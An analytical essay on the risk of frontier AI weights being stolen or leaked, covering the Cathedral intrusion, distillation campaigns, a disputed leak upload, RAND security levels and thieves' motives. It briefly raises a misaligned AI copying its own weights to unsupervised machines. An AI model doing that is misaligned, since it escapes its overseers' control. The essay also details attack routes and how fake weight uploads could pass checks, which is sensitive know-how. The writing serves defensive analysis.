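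The October incident took place under an Anthropic programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Researchers at Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE, tried for a few days to get into Anthropic's systems. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service where staff discuss Anthropic's advanced models.

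Anthropic said that Cathedral had not accessed source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Cathedral does not seem to have claimed otherwise, though the two disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the consequences for national security and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. The blogger thezvi called the intrusion the "scariest hack" of that period.

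The worry is reasonable even though no weights were lost, because internal messages can tell an intruder who works on a model and which systems they use, which would help someone plan a theft. But reading a company's messages is different from copying its most closely guarded files, and the published accounts don't describe how well Cathedral could have attacked the systems that hold the weights.

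In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files would have helped a competitor build systems for training large models, but they did not include a trained model. The case still bears on the risk to weights because it shows that an employee with legitimate access can take valuable secrets without a break-in.

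### Copying a model through its answers

Nobody has shown that a company stole frontier weights, but American developers and officials say that Chinese companies routinely copy the abilities of closed models by distillation. In distillation, a company sends a closed model many prompts and trains a new model on the answers.

Let $p_T(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the closed model, the *teacher*, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $p_S(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the new model, the *student*. Training adjusts the student to make the collected answers more probable, which means reducing the average of $-\log p_S(y \mid x)$. For a given prompt, over many answers, that average approaches

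$$H(p_T) + \sum_y p_T(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $H(p_T)$ measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are, and the student cannot affect it. The sum is zero only if the student gives every answer as often as the teacher does. Training therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of prompts the distiller sent.

The formula also shows the limits of distillation. The distiller learns nothing directly about how the teacher behaves on prompts that nobody sent. If the teacher refuses to help with a weapon, the distiller collects a refusal. A small student may also be unable to imitate a much larger teacher, however many examples it gets. General skills such as programming or careful reasoning do transfer, and could be useful for harmful purposes that the teacher would have refused to assist. The student's developer also decides how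 often it refuses, and can publish its weights.

Many companies hide their models' *reasoning traces*, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Some distillation campaigns have tried to extract these traces because they show how to work through a problem.

Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could reach. By the autumn, Anthropic had reported campaigns involving seven Chinese laboratories. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that three US security agencies had accused six China-based companies of distilling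 Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of text compared with what models are pretrained on. If each exchange had 2,000 *tokens* (the word fragments that models read and write), which is only a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 1.4 trillion, about 44 times as many. Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, but it would be more useful in the later stages of training, where a modest number of good examples can teach a model to solve problems or use tools.

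On 30 September, OpenAI gave a more detailed account of one campaign. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, the campaign began on 1 July and used prompts designed to reveal hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests using one such technique, from more than 4,000 users. It eventually identified more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts, and it had shut the campaign down by 28 July. OpenAI was not sure they all belonged to one group, but it linked a core group to Moonshot AI. It also said Moonshot had not hacked its systems, broken encryption or accessed a database. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

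Business Today raised the possibility that the campaign had helped train Kimi K3, but the dates make that only partly plausible. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so answers collected during the surge on 24 and 25 July came too late for the launched version. Answers from the first two weeks of July could have been used in the final stages of training, and later ones could have helped train a successor.

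The companies have tightened their defences. Anthropic said early evidence showed that distillers were obtaining 90% to 99% less data, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. But a company can only count the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. Some distillers also seem to have switched to other models. IBTimes UK relayed a report from The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because its defences were looser.

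Blocking accounts does not stop a distiller who buys other people's conversations with a closed model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this method harder to stop than direct extraction. The provider sees ordinary customers doing ordinary work, and the conversations are sold afterwards.

Nobody knows how much all this has helped the open-weight developers. Nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data that would connect a campaign to a finished model. IBTimes UK noted that similar answers do not prove that one model learned from another. Two models can sound alike because their developers trained them on similar text, and the internet now contains a great deal of AI-written material that ends up in training data unintentionally.

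Even with complete logs, we would not know how well the student model would have performed without the copied answers. The defences improved before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, yet its lag at release was shorter than Kimi K3's. That could mean that distillation mattered little, that Moonshot found another supply of answers, or that it improved its own methods. The accusers are commercial rivals of the accused, which is a reason to want the evidence made public, but the three agencies' warning makes it hard to dismiss the accusations as mere marketing.

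### The numbat upload and how to test a claimed leak

On 1 November 2026 an anonymous user, burner22, uploaded files to Hugging Face that would have been the first leak of frontier weights if they had been genuine. In *numbat*, burner22 described them as an unfinished version of Anthropic's next model in the Mythos class. The claimed model had about 14 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest LLaMA, in 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes. burner22 answered "Yes" when asked "Is this real?" but declined to explain where the files came from.

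The size looked wrong at first sight, because Hugging Face's page showed 6.8 trillion parameters, about half the claimed number. This has an innocent explanation. burner22 said that the weights were in NVFP4, a format that stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights. That comes to 4.5 bits, or 0.5625 bytes, per weight, so 7.72 terabytes would hold

$$\frac{7.72 \times 10^{12}}{0.5625} \approx 13.7 \times 10^{12}$$

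weights, which agrees with the claim. Two 4-bit weights fit into one byte, and a counter that treats each byte as a single number will find roughly half as many.

The agreement does not prove that the upload is genuine, since a forger can do the same arithmetic. Hugging Face takes its parameter count from the *header* of each file, a short description of the contents, and never reads the weights. An anonymous prankster exploited this with *vacuum-16t*, a repository whose headers list 16.5 trillion parameters, all of them zero. The site's upload system sends identical blocks of data only once, so uploading 8.25 terabytes of zeros required sending only about 692 kilobytes. Anyone who reads part of the data will notice the zeros. Random numbers would be more convincing but would take far longer to upload.

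burner22's other evidence was no harder to fake. One argument was that "numbat" appeared as a codename in the leaked source code of Claude Code, in a comment about removing a section when the model launched. That code had been public since March, so anyone could have borrowed the name. Another was that the model's design matched what one would expect of Anthropic, but Anthropic does not publish the designs of its models. burner22 also pointed out that the files were consistent with one another and decoded correctly. A program that writes random numbers in the right format would produce files with the same properties.

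The commands that burner22 offered for "verification" were even weaker. One counts the items in the first file, and the other prints the total size from an index that the uploader supplied. Although burner22 vouched on the same page for every number in all 772 weight files, the description of the contents listed only the first file, and burner22 told readers to be patient because the rest were uploading.

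People could check the earlier LLaMA leak against Meta's official files, and the miqu leak against the behaviour of Mistral's models. They could do neither with Numbat, because no outsider had an official copy and the model was supposedly unreleased, so there was no public service to compare it with. Running it would also have been expensive. By burner22's estimate, just holding the weights would take about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 AI chips.

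Testers can learn something without running the whole model. Training leaves patterns in the large tables of numbers, or *matrices*, that make up a model. Suppose that a matrix has $m$ rows and $n$ columns and that a forger has filled it with independent random numbers of average zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its largest *singular value*, the greatest factor by which it can stretch an input, will then be close to

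$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n}\right).$$

For a random square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $\sigma = 1$, the limit on singular values is 128. Trained matrices usually have some singular values well above the random limit. A tester can check for this with only one of the 772 files, about 10 gigabytes, and the check would expose a crude forgery. Storing the weights in 4 bits adds noise but normally leaves the large patterns intact.

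A more careful forger could copy matrices from an open-weight model, so the tester should also compare the file with published models. Anthropic's service reports how many tokens a text contains, so the tester can also check whether the leaked *tokeniser*, the component that splits text into tokens, gives the same counts. A mismatch would prove little in this case, because a new model may have a new tokeniser. A match would be only moderately strong evidence, because a forger could tune the tokeniser to produce it.

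If a file passes these tests, someone still has to run the model on questions written after the upload, so that memorised answers cannot help. Good results would show that the model is strong, but not who made it. Identifying the maker takes a match with a known copy, distinctive behaviour that outsiders can later check against the released model, or confirmation from the developer. A copyright takedown notice can amount to confirmation, since the sender has to claim ownership, as Meta did over LLaMA. A developer's silence is hard to interpret, because a company might ignore an obvious fake but might also prefer not to draw attention to a real leak.

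None of burner22's evidence settles whether numbat is a real leak, and Anthropic is not known to have confirmed that it is. The page recorded 5,846 downloads in a month, but that does not show that anyone downloaded all 7.72 terabytes, and none of the hosting companies connected to Hugging Face was running the model. The upload is much more likely to be a hoax, so it should not be counted as a leak. If a similar upload passed the tests that burner22's evidence did not cover, the count would change within days.

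### Thefts that the public record would miss

The record is most reliable for weights that reach the public. People who download a frontier model will run it, compare it with the original and talk about it, as they did with miqu, which they identified in about three days. A leak could stay obscure if only a few people had enough hardware to test it, but a widely used model would be hard to overlook. A thief who keeps quiet leaves much less evidence, so the record contains little information about secret theft.

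A company may fail to notice an intruder. The Discord group still had access to Mythos when Bloomberg reported on it, and Anthropic then said that it was investigating. Anthropic's monitoring did better in October, when it flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. ITHome's *Anthropic 确认其内部系统遭访问* relayed Anthropic's statement that it had no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws. But a real attacker would have had more reason than a paid tester to avoid notice, and the monitoring might have missed one. Bengio and colleagues caution that defences may fail against the most capable attackers, who are also the most likely to hide their tracks.

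A company may also know of a theft and not announce it. Disclosure could frighten customers and investors, and investigators may want time before the thief learns of the discovery. Even incidents that didn't involve stolen weights have become public slowly and indirectly. Cathedral reported its findings in early October, and the public learned of them on 26 October from The Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. Ding began copying Google's files in 2022, and the charges became public in March 2024. A theft of weights in the second half of 2026 could therefore be under investigation now without any public sign.

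A state that steals weights would have little reason to publish them, because publication would give rivals the same model, alert the victim, and perhaps reveal how the thief got in. After the Cathedral report, an unnamed senior US official suggested that Chinese organisations would have little trouble doing what a new start-up had done. This is an opinion about what those organisations could do, and neither it nor Lindner's remark is evidence that China holds any frontier weights.

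A stolen copy could still reach the public later, through a second thief or a careless official. But with open models three to seven months behind closed ones, a copy that stayed secret for a year would probably be no more capable than models the public could already download.

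## How well are frontier weights protected?

A theft of frontier weights might never become public, so the best evidence about the risk comes from the defences around them. Developers claim that these defences would stop most criminals, but none claims that they would stop the best-resourced state agencies. No outsider has published an inspection that confirms the claim about criminals.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

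Most discussions of the subject use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which the American research organisation RAND published to give companies and governments a shared vocabulary. The report sorts attackers into five classes of *operational capacity* (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five *security levels* (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop attackers in the matching class and below. The table condenses these definitions, which are reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study on protecting research ideas.

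| Attackers | Typical examples | People and time | Budget for one operation | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
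| OC4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

State agencies also have advantages beyond the budget, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The strongest can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Insiders belong in OC3 because stopping a disgruntled senior researcher takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal syndicate, though some of the measures differ.

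The assurance is weaker at the top level of the scale. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to get at weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. RAND included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. RAND generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the method it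 counters. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states.

The scores summarise expert opinion, not measured success rates. The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals and disagreed most about states. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scores for the lower levels are therefore more reliable than those for the higher ones. The scores may also be too low for states, because several officials told the team that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

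Each level adds measures to the ones below it. SL1 and SL2 are ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, strong logins, and keeping weights on a limited number of monitored servers. SL2 does not cover insiders. At SL3, the company lets staff use weights only through software that makes copying hard, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and has two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, and all weights except the copies that serve customers must be kept on a network with no outside connection.

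In 2024 RAND assessed the industry rather than individual companies. It listed eight urgent steps that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented, including cutting the number of people with access, running insider-threat programmes and adding layers of defence. Most were achievable in about a year. Several of the steps belong to SL3, so the industry as a whole had not reached that level. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and thought the measures needed against the strongest states might take about five years to develop and install.

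The non-profit SL5 Task Force has since begun to work out what SL5, the highest level, would involve. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, close to RAND's estimate, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this did not commit their companies to anything.

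Developers do not publish which security level they have reached, so a speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, could only offer a personal estimate. The speaker also said that some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. If that is true of a frontier model, its developer has not even reached SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

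### What developers promise

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original 2023 policy as a set of if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model reached a certain capability. In May 2025 the company activated a set of safeguards called ASL-3. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes the security part, which covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", an exception that Anthropic added the same month. ASL-3 is therefore close to SL3 but may be weaker against insiders, since RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team.

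Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for any model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations alone, because a careful company that paused would let the least careful ones set the pace.

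That reasoning is partly right for weight security. If three companies hold equally capable models, a thief needs only one of them, so the best-protected company cannot preserve the lag by itself. But a company can secure its weights without stopping work, and a theft from Anthropic would do just as much harm whether or not its rivals were careless. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

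Anthropic's systems could reach the capability for which it recommends SL4 before the company finishes the work that would bring it closer to SL4. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but it aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It postponed the first phase of its more experimental security projects from May to September 2026 to free people for that list, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

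The other developers have published less about weights. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised security controls for models that it rates "High" in a dangerous capability, and to halt development of any "Critical" model until it had specified strict enough controls. It did not tie either rating to a RAND level. Google DeepMind used RAND levels in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, recommending roughly SL2 for models that help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Like Anthropic, it warned that whether it adopts these levels might depend on what other companies do.

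Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 would restrict access to a model with critical risks to a small number of experts, and protect it against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition could excuse many gaps in security. In August 2025 xAI claimed that its security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor", which covers criminals but not states.

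Most leading Chinese developers publish their best weights, so they have little to protect after release, though a theft could still bring a model out early. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include investing in safeguards for unreleased weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign. Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI signed the security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a company to name the attackers it intends to stop, including outside criminals and insiders. The code exempts any model less capable than one already available for download, so the duty to protect a closed model's weights lasts only about as long as the lag between closed and open models.

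### Who checks the promises

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found that most such measures were still voluntary. A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries identified four things that make such rules work: capable institutions, clear requirements, compliance checks, and enforcement. Frontier AI has draft requirements, but there is little public evidence that anyone checks compliance.

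Anthropic's policy provides for independent reviewers to examine its Risk Reports, in which it explains how dangerous its models are and what it does about the danger. Reading a company's account of its defences is useful, but it is a weaker test than trying to break through them. Outsiders have also tried to break in, most recently the start-up Cathedral in October 2026, which got into Anthropic's business software but, according to Anthropic, did not reach its weights.

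Companies have a good reason to withhold details about their security. Anthropic, for example, removes parts of its roadmap before publication so that attackers don't learn about its current protections. An auditor could inspect everything in confidence and publish only the RAND security level the company had reached, but no frontier developer has published such a result.

Companies sometimes miss their own failures, which strengthens the case for outside checks. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The filters are unrelated to weight storage, but a company could miss a gap in its weight security in the same way, and would have fewer warning signs.

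*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society about what the field should do next. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance, and standards for expert teams that test defences by attacking them ranked second in value for money. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, as the paper discloses. The interviewees' priorities still deserve attention, partly because in 2024 RAND had already recommended two of the top ten, encrypting models while they run and building tamper-proof hardware for weights.

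### Where the copies are

A company can protect its main store of weights very well and still lose them through a copy kept elsewhere. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate attack route. It considers five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, public service, and installation on another organisation's premises.

Commercial success leads companies to make more copies of their models' weights. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models through the large cloud companies as well as directly, so the weights run in data centres operated by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Google also sells a version of Gemini that customers can run on servers in their own buildings, without an internet connection. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Outside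 testers usually need only access through the service, not a copy of the weights.

Suppose that copy $i$ has several layers of security, and that layer $j$ fails against a given attacker with probability $q_{ij}$. If all failures are independent, the chance that the attacker gets at least one copy is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i \Bigl(1 - \prod_j q_{ij}\Bigr).$$

If a copy of the weights sits behind four layers of security that each fail one time in ten, it will be stolen one time in 10,000, provided the layers fail independently. If the company keeps a second copy behind only one such layer, the chance of theft rises to just over 10%, almost all of it from the second copy. Real failures are not independent, since one stolen administrator's account may open several layers at once, which is why RAND counts only independent layers.

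The people who received LLaMA and miqu could copy the files, with little besides a licence, or perhaps a watermark, to discourage them. If each of 300 such recipients had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model within a year, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of them did.

A cloud company is in a different position from those recipients. Its contracts, reputation and technical controls all discourage it from touching a customer's weights, but its staff control the buildings and much of the equipment. The LessWrong post points out that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage includes espionage by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and argues that the company probably fails to keep it. A cloud company would lose far more than it gained by stealing a major customer's weights, so the promise matters more as protection against a rogue employee. But Anthropic promised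 to withstand an attempt, so a low chance of one does not satisfy the commitment.

Weights stored on a customer's premises are even harder to protect, because the customer has unlimited time with the machine. A developer can encrypt the weights so that the customer never sees them, but this protection is only as strong as the hardware's security.

### What stands in a thief's way

Their size gives weights one security advantage over other secrets. An engineer can remember the idea behind a training method, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but nobody can memorise several terabytes. A 5-terabyte file takes about 83 minutes to send at one gigabyte a second, but 58 days at one megabyte a second.

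A company can therefore slow theft by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The limit need not hurt customers much, because text takes up little data. Servers that produce 100,000 tokens a second send out roughly 0.4 megabytes a second, since a token averages about four characters. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits in SL4, although its experts argued heatedly over them. Some thought the limits highly effective and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Research published in January 2026 found that the size of the weights protects them less than security planners had assumed.

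Limits on data transfer also hinder the company's own work, since training and research move far more data than a chatbot does. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, and having staff carry any larger transfer on encrypted physical media. They admit that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which is a serious objection for companies that spread training over distant data centres.

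Encryption protects weights while they are stored or being transferred, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. *Confidential computing* keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the most promising next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. The technology had improved by 2026 but still had gaps. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and that chip makers do not claim their protections withstand physical attacks. Copies in customers' buildings are the most exposed to such attacks.

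Other measures address the risk from insiders, which RAND's experts agreed was major. The conviction of the Google engineer Linwei Ding shows that the concern is realistic. Under *two-person control*, no one can carry out a sensitive operation alone, so a thief would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to critical operations on protected models and to entry into the areas that hold them. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. The number of people with access would matter less if software let researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

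Screening staff is harder for a company than for a government, because a company cannot check most of the relevant facts about a person's life. The draft standard sorts staff into five levels, with deeper interviews and closer monitoring for those nearest the weights, and calls this the strongest feasible private substitute for security clearances. A foreign agency can spend years placing or recruiting one employee, and the standard leaves open whether any private system would be enough against a determined state, or whether governments would have to share information or pass new laws.

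Much stronger protection already seems possible for some uses. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running a finished model in sealed sections, with links that physically carry data in only one direction. According to the report, organisations could build it with proven technology. But the software would be fixed and connections limited, so the report recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. It would not suit a company that updates its models every few weeks and serves millions of people.

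### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

RAND's experts scored attackers in 2024, before AI could do much hacking on its own. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded AI company. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

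Flaws that a software maker does not yet know about, called *zero-days*, are central to RAND's scale. Its team called for four independent layers of security at SL4 partly because states have large numbers of zero-days. If a criminal group could get them from an AI model, it would have some of a state's capabilities without needing a state's budget, and current SL3 measures would no longer reliably stop it. The definitions of the levels would still hold, but a company would need more measures to meet the same level. This makes older security claims, including xAI's from August 2025, less reassuring.

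AI helps less with other methods of attack. A thief still has to bribe an employee, enter a building or tamper with a chip in person, although they might use a model to help choose the target or write a convincing message.

Defenders usually get new capabilities before the public does. A developer can use its best model to secure its own code months before users outside any provider's control have an equally good one. The lag therefore helps protect the developer's weights, and the theft of those weights would end the lag. The protection is incomplete because attackers can also use closed models until a provider stops them, and a strong state may have capable models of its own.

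Flaws also have to be fixed once they are found. A company can fix its own code quickly, but it depends on hundreds of suppliers to fix the rest, and Cathedral got into Anthropic through a supplier's software. Anthropic also aims, by January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. If that works, it would help most against insiders, whom human reviewers struggle to monitor because much of what a thief does looks like ordinary work.

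Thiergart and colleagues also count a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company as an insider threat, but their first draft includes no measures designed specifically for that threat.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no separate cybersecurity category in its policy, which sets no level of hacking ability at which the company must strengthen its defences. Anthropic is evidently responding to the danger anyway. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, hacking ability was the biggest cause of changes in that document, including changes to its appendix on weight security.

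For the next year or two, AI probably raises the risk from criminals more than the risk from the strongest states. Those states could already find zero-days and run long operations, so better hacking tools mainly save them time. Criminal groups gain abilities they previously lacked, and ASL-3 and most other published commitments are meant to protect against these groups.

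## Would stolen weights reach ordinary users, and could they run them?

Ordinary people could use a stolen frontier model only if someone published it and they had the hardware to run it. Most of those able to steal frontier weights have good reasons to keep them private, and renting hardware for the largest models can cost thousands of dollars a day. These obstacles would keep a stolen model from most people for a while but do little to stop a criminal group with money and skill.

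### Who would publish, sell or hide the weights?

Banerjee's post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists seven possible motives for a theft. A thief might want to sell access to the model, learn how the developer built it, misuse it without its safeguards, sell the weights to a government, use a model before its release, or give it away out of conviction. The seventh possibility is that the thief is a misaligned AI copying its own weights to machines where nobody supervises it. Banerjee wrote the post in little more than an hour, and a reader pointed out that its comments on the first two motives are reasons not to steal weights. The list is still a good starting point because most of the motives give a thief a reason for secrecy.

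A state that stole a model would usually gain most by keeping it secret. Banerjee imagines a model that a company uses only internally and that makes AI research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal it to catch up. Publishing the weights would give rivals the same model, and could damage the country's diplomatic relations if other governments found out it had stolen them. A government that has too few chips to use the model itself and mainly wants to hurt American companies has less reason for secrecy. It might publish the weights anonymously and deny any involvement.

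A rival company would also keep quiet about a stolen model. It could use the model internally, but offering it to customers would be risky because the original developer might recognise it. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to behave unusually when given a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on a suspicious service. A thief could learn a model's design from its weights but little about how the developer trained it, although anyone who could reach the weights would probably have taken research secrets too.

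Distillation gives a rival many of the benefits of stealing weights at lower risk. When OpenAI found the campaign it linked to Moonshot, it blocked the activity and shared its findings with other AI developers and governments, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. A company caught with stolen weights could expect much worse, including criminal charges.

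Banerjee thinks a state might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, but doubts they are worth that much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Criminals mostly want money, and Banerjee argues that a thief could not make any from a public service, because OpenAI and its competitors have more chips and lower costs. That is probably true of a service for ordinary customers, but a criminal service could charge more for answers that legitimate companies refuse to give, and could do so without publishing the weights.

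Banerjee's list leaves out extortion. Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, often also threaten to publish stolen data. A gang that had a frontier model's weights could threaten the developer in the same way. If the developer refused to pay, the gang would have a reason to publish the weights, because future victims would be less likely to pay if it didn't carry out its threats.

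Activists who believe that AI should be free for everyone would publish the weights at once. Banerjee thinks they are very unlikely to break into a frontier company unless hacking becomes much easier, which AI may bring about. Insiders don't need to break in, and there is no sign that anyone paid the people who leaked LLaMA and miqu. An insider who wanted money or had been recruited by a foreign agency would give the weights to a buyer or the agency instead of publishing them.

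| Taker | Gain from publishing | Gain from selling | Gain from hiding | Most likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Small, unless it mainly wants to hurt a rival | Small | Large | Hide |
| Rival company | Almost none | Almost none | Moderate | Hide |
| Criminal group | Makes its threats credible | Large, if it finds a buyer | Moderate, for its own attacks | Sell or extort, then perhaps publish |
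| Activist | Large | None | None | Publish |
| Insider | Depends on the person | Large, but dangerous | Small | Publish or sell |
| The model itself | None | None | Large | Hide |

The strongest attackers on RAND's scale therefore have the least reason to publish stolen weights, and the activists most eager to publish them probably couldn't steal a frontier model. Insiders are a worrying exception, since some have both the access and the motive. Weights could also leak from a thief who meant to keep them secret, just as the US National Security Agency's (NSA) own hacking tools leaked.

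### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

According to *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (Schneier, 2017), a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole a few disks full of NSA secrets in 2013. The disks held tools for breaking into widely used products, including Microsoft Windows and Cisco routers. The public did not learn of the theft for about three years.

On 15 August 2016 the group put the tools up for auction, with a free sample and an encrypted file that supposedly held the rest. It asked for 1 million bitcoin, then about $500 million. Radware's *The Shadow Brokers went dark, the NSA weakened and exposed* reports that by 1 October the bids totalled little more than 1.7 bitcoin, or $1,082. The group then asked the public for 10,000 bitcoin, about $6.4 million, and promised to publish the file's password once it had the money.

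The group did not get the money, but it published anyway. Mnemonic (2017) records that it released the password to one of the encrypted files on 8 April 2017. Six days later it released more tools, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Four weeks later, on 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware began using EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer. Reuters' *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reported infections in at least 150 countries, and Schneier put the number of infected computers in the hundreds of thousands.

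A state that stole frontier weights would have strong reason to guard them, but a second thief with different motives could take them and publish them. The NSA also had strong reason to protect its hacking tools, yet a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained and published some of them. Many analysts suspected that Russian intelligence was behind the group. Nobody has proved this publicly, but if it is true, states do sometimes publish what they steal.

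The auction also supports Banerjee's doubts about the market for stolen weights. Anonymous sellers struggle to prove that their goods are real, and cheated buyers have no one to complain to. But a weak market does not make publication less likely, because a thief who cannot find a buyer may give the files away out of spite or for attention.

Strangers can also improve published tools. According to De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, someone modified EXTRABACON, one of the leaked tools, to work on newer versions of Cisco's software. Volunteers similarly added the conversational tuning that Meta had left out of LLaMA.

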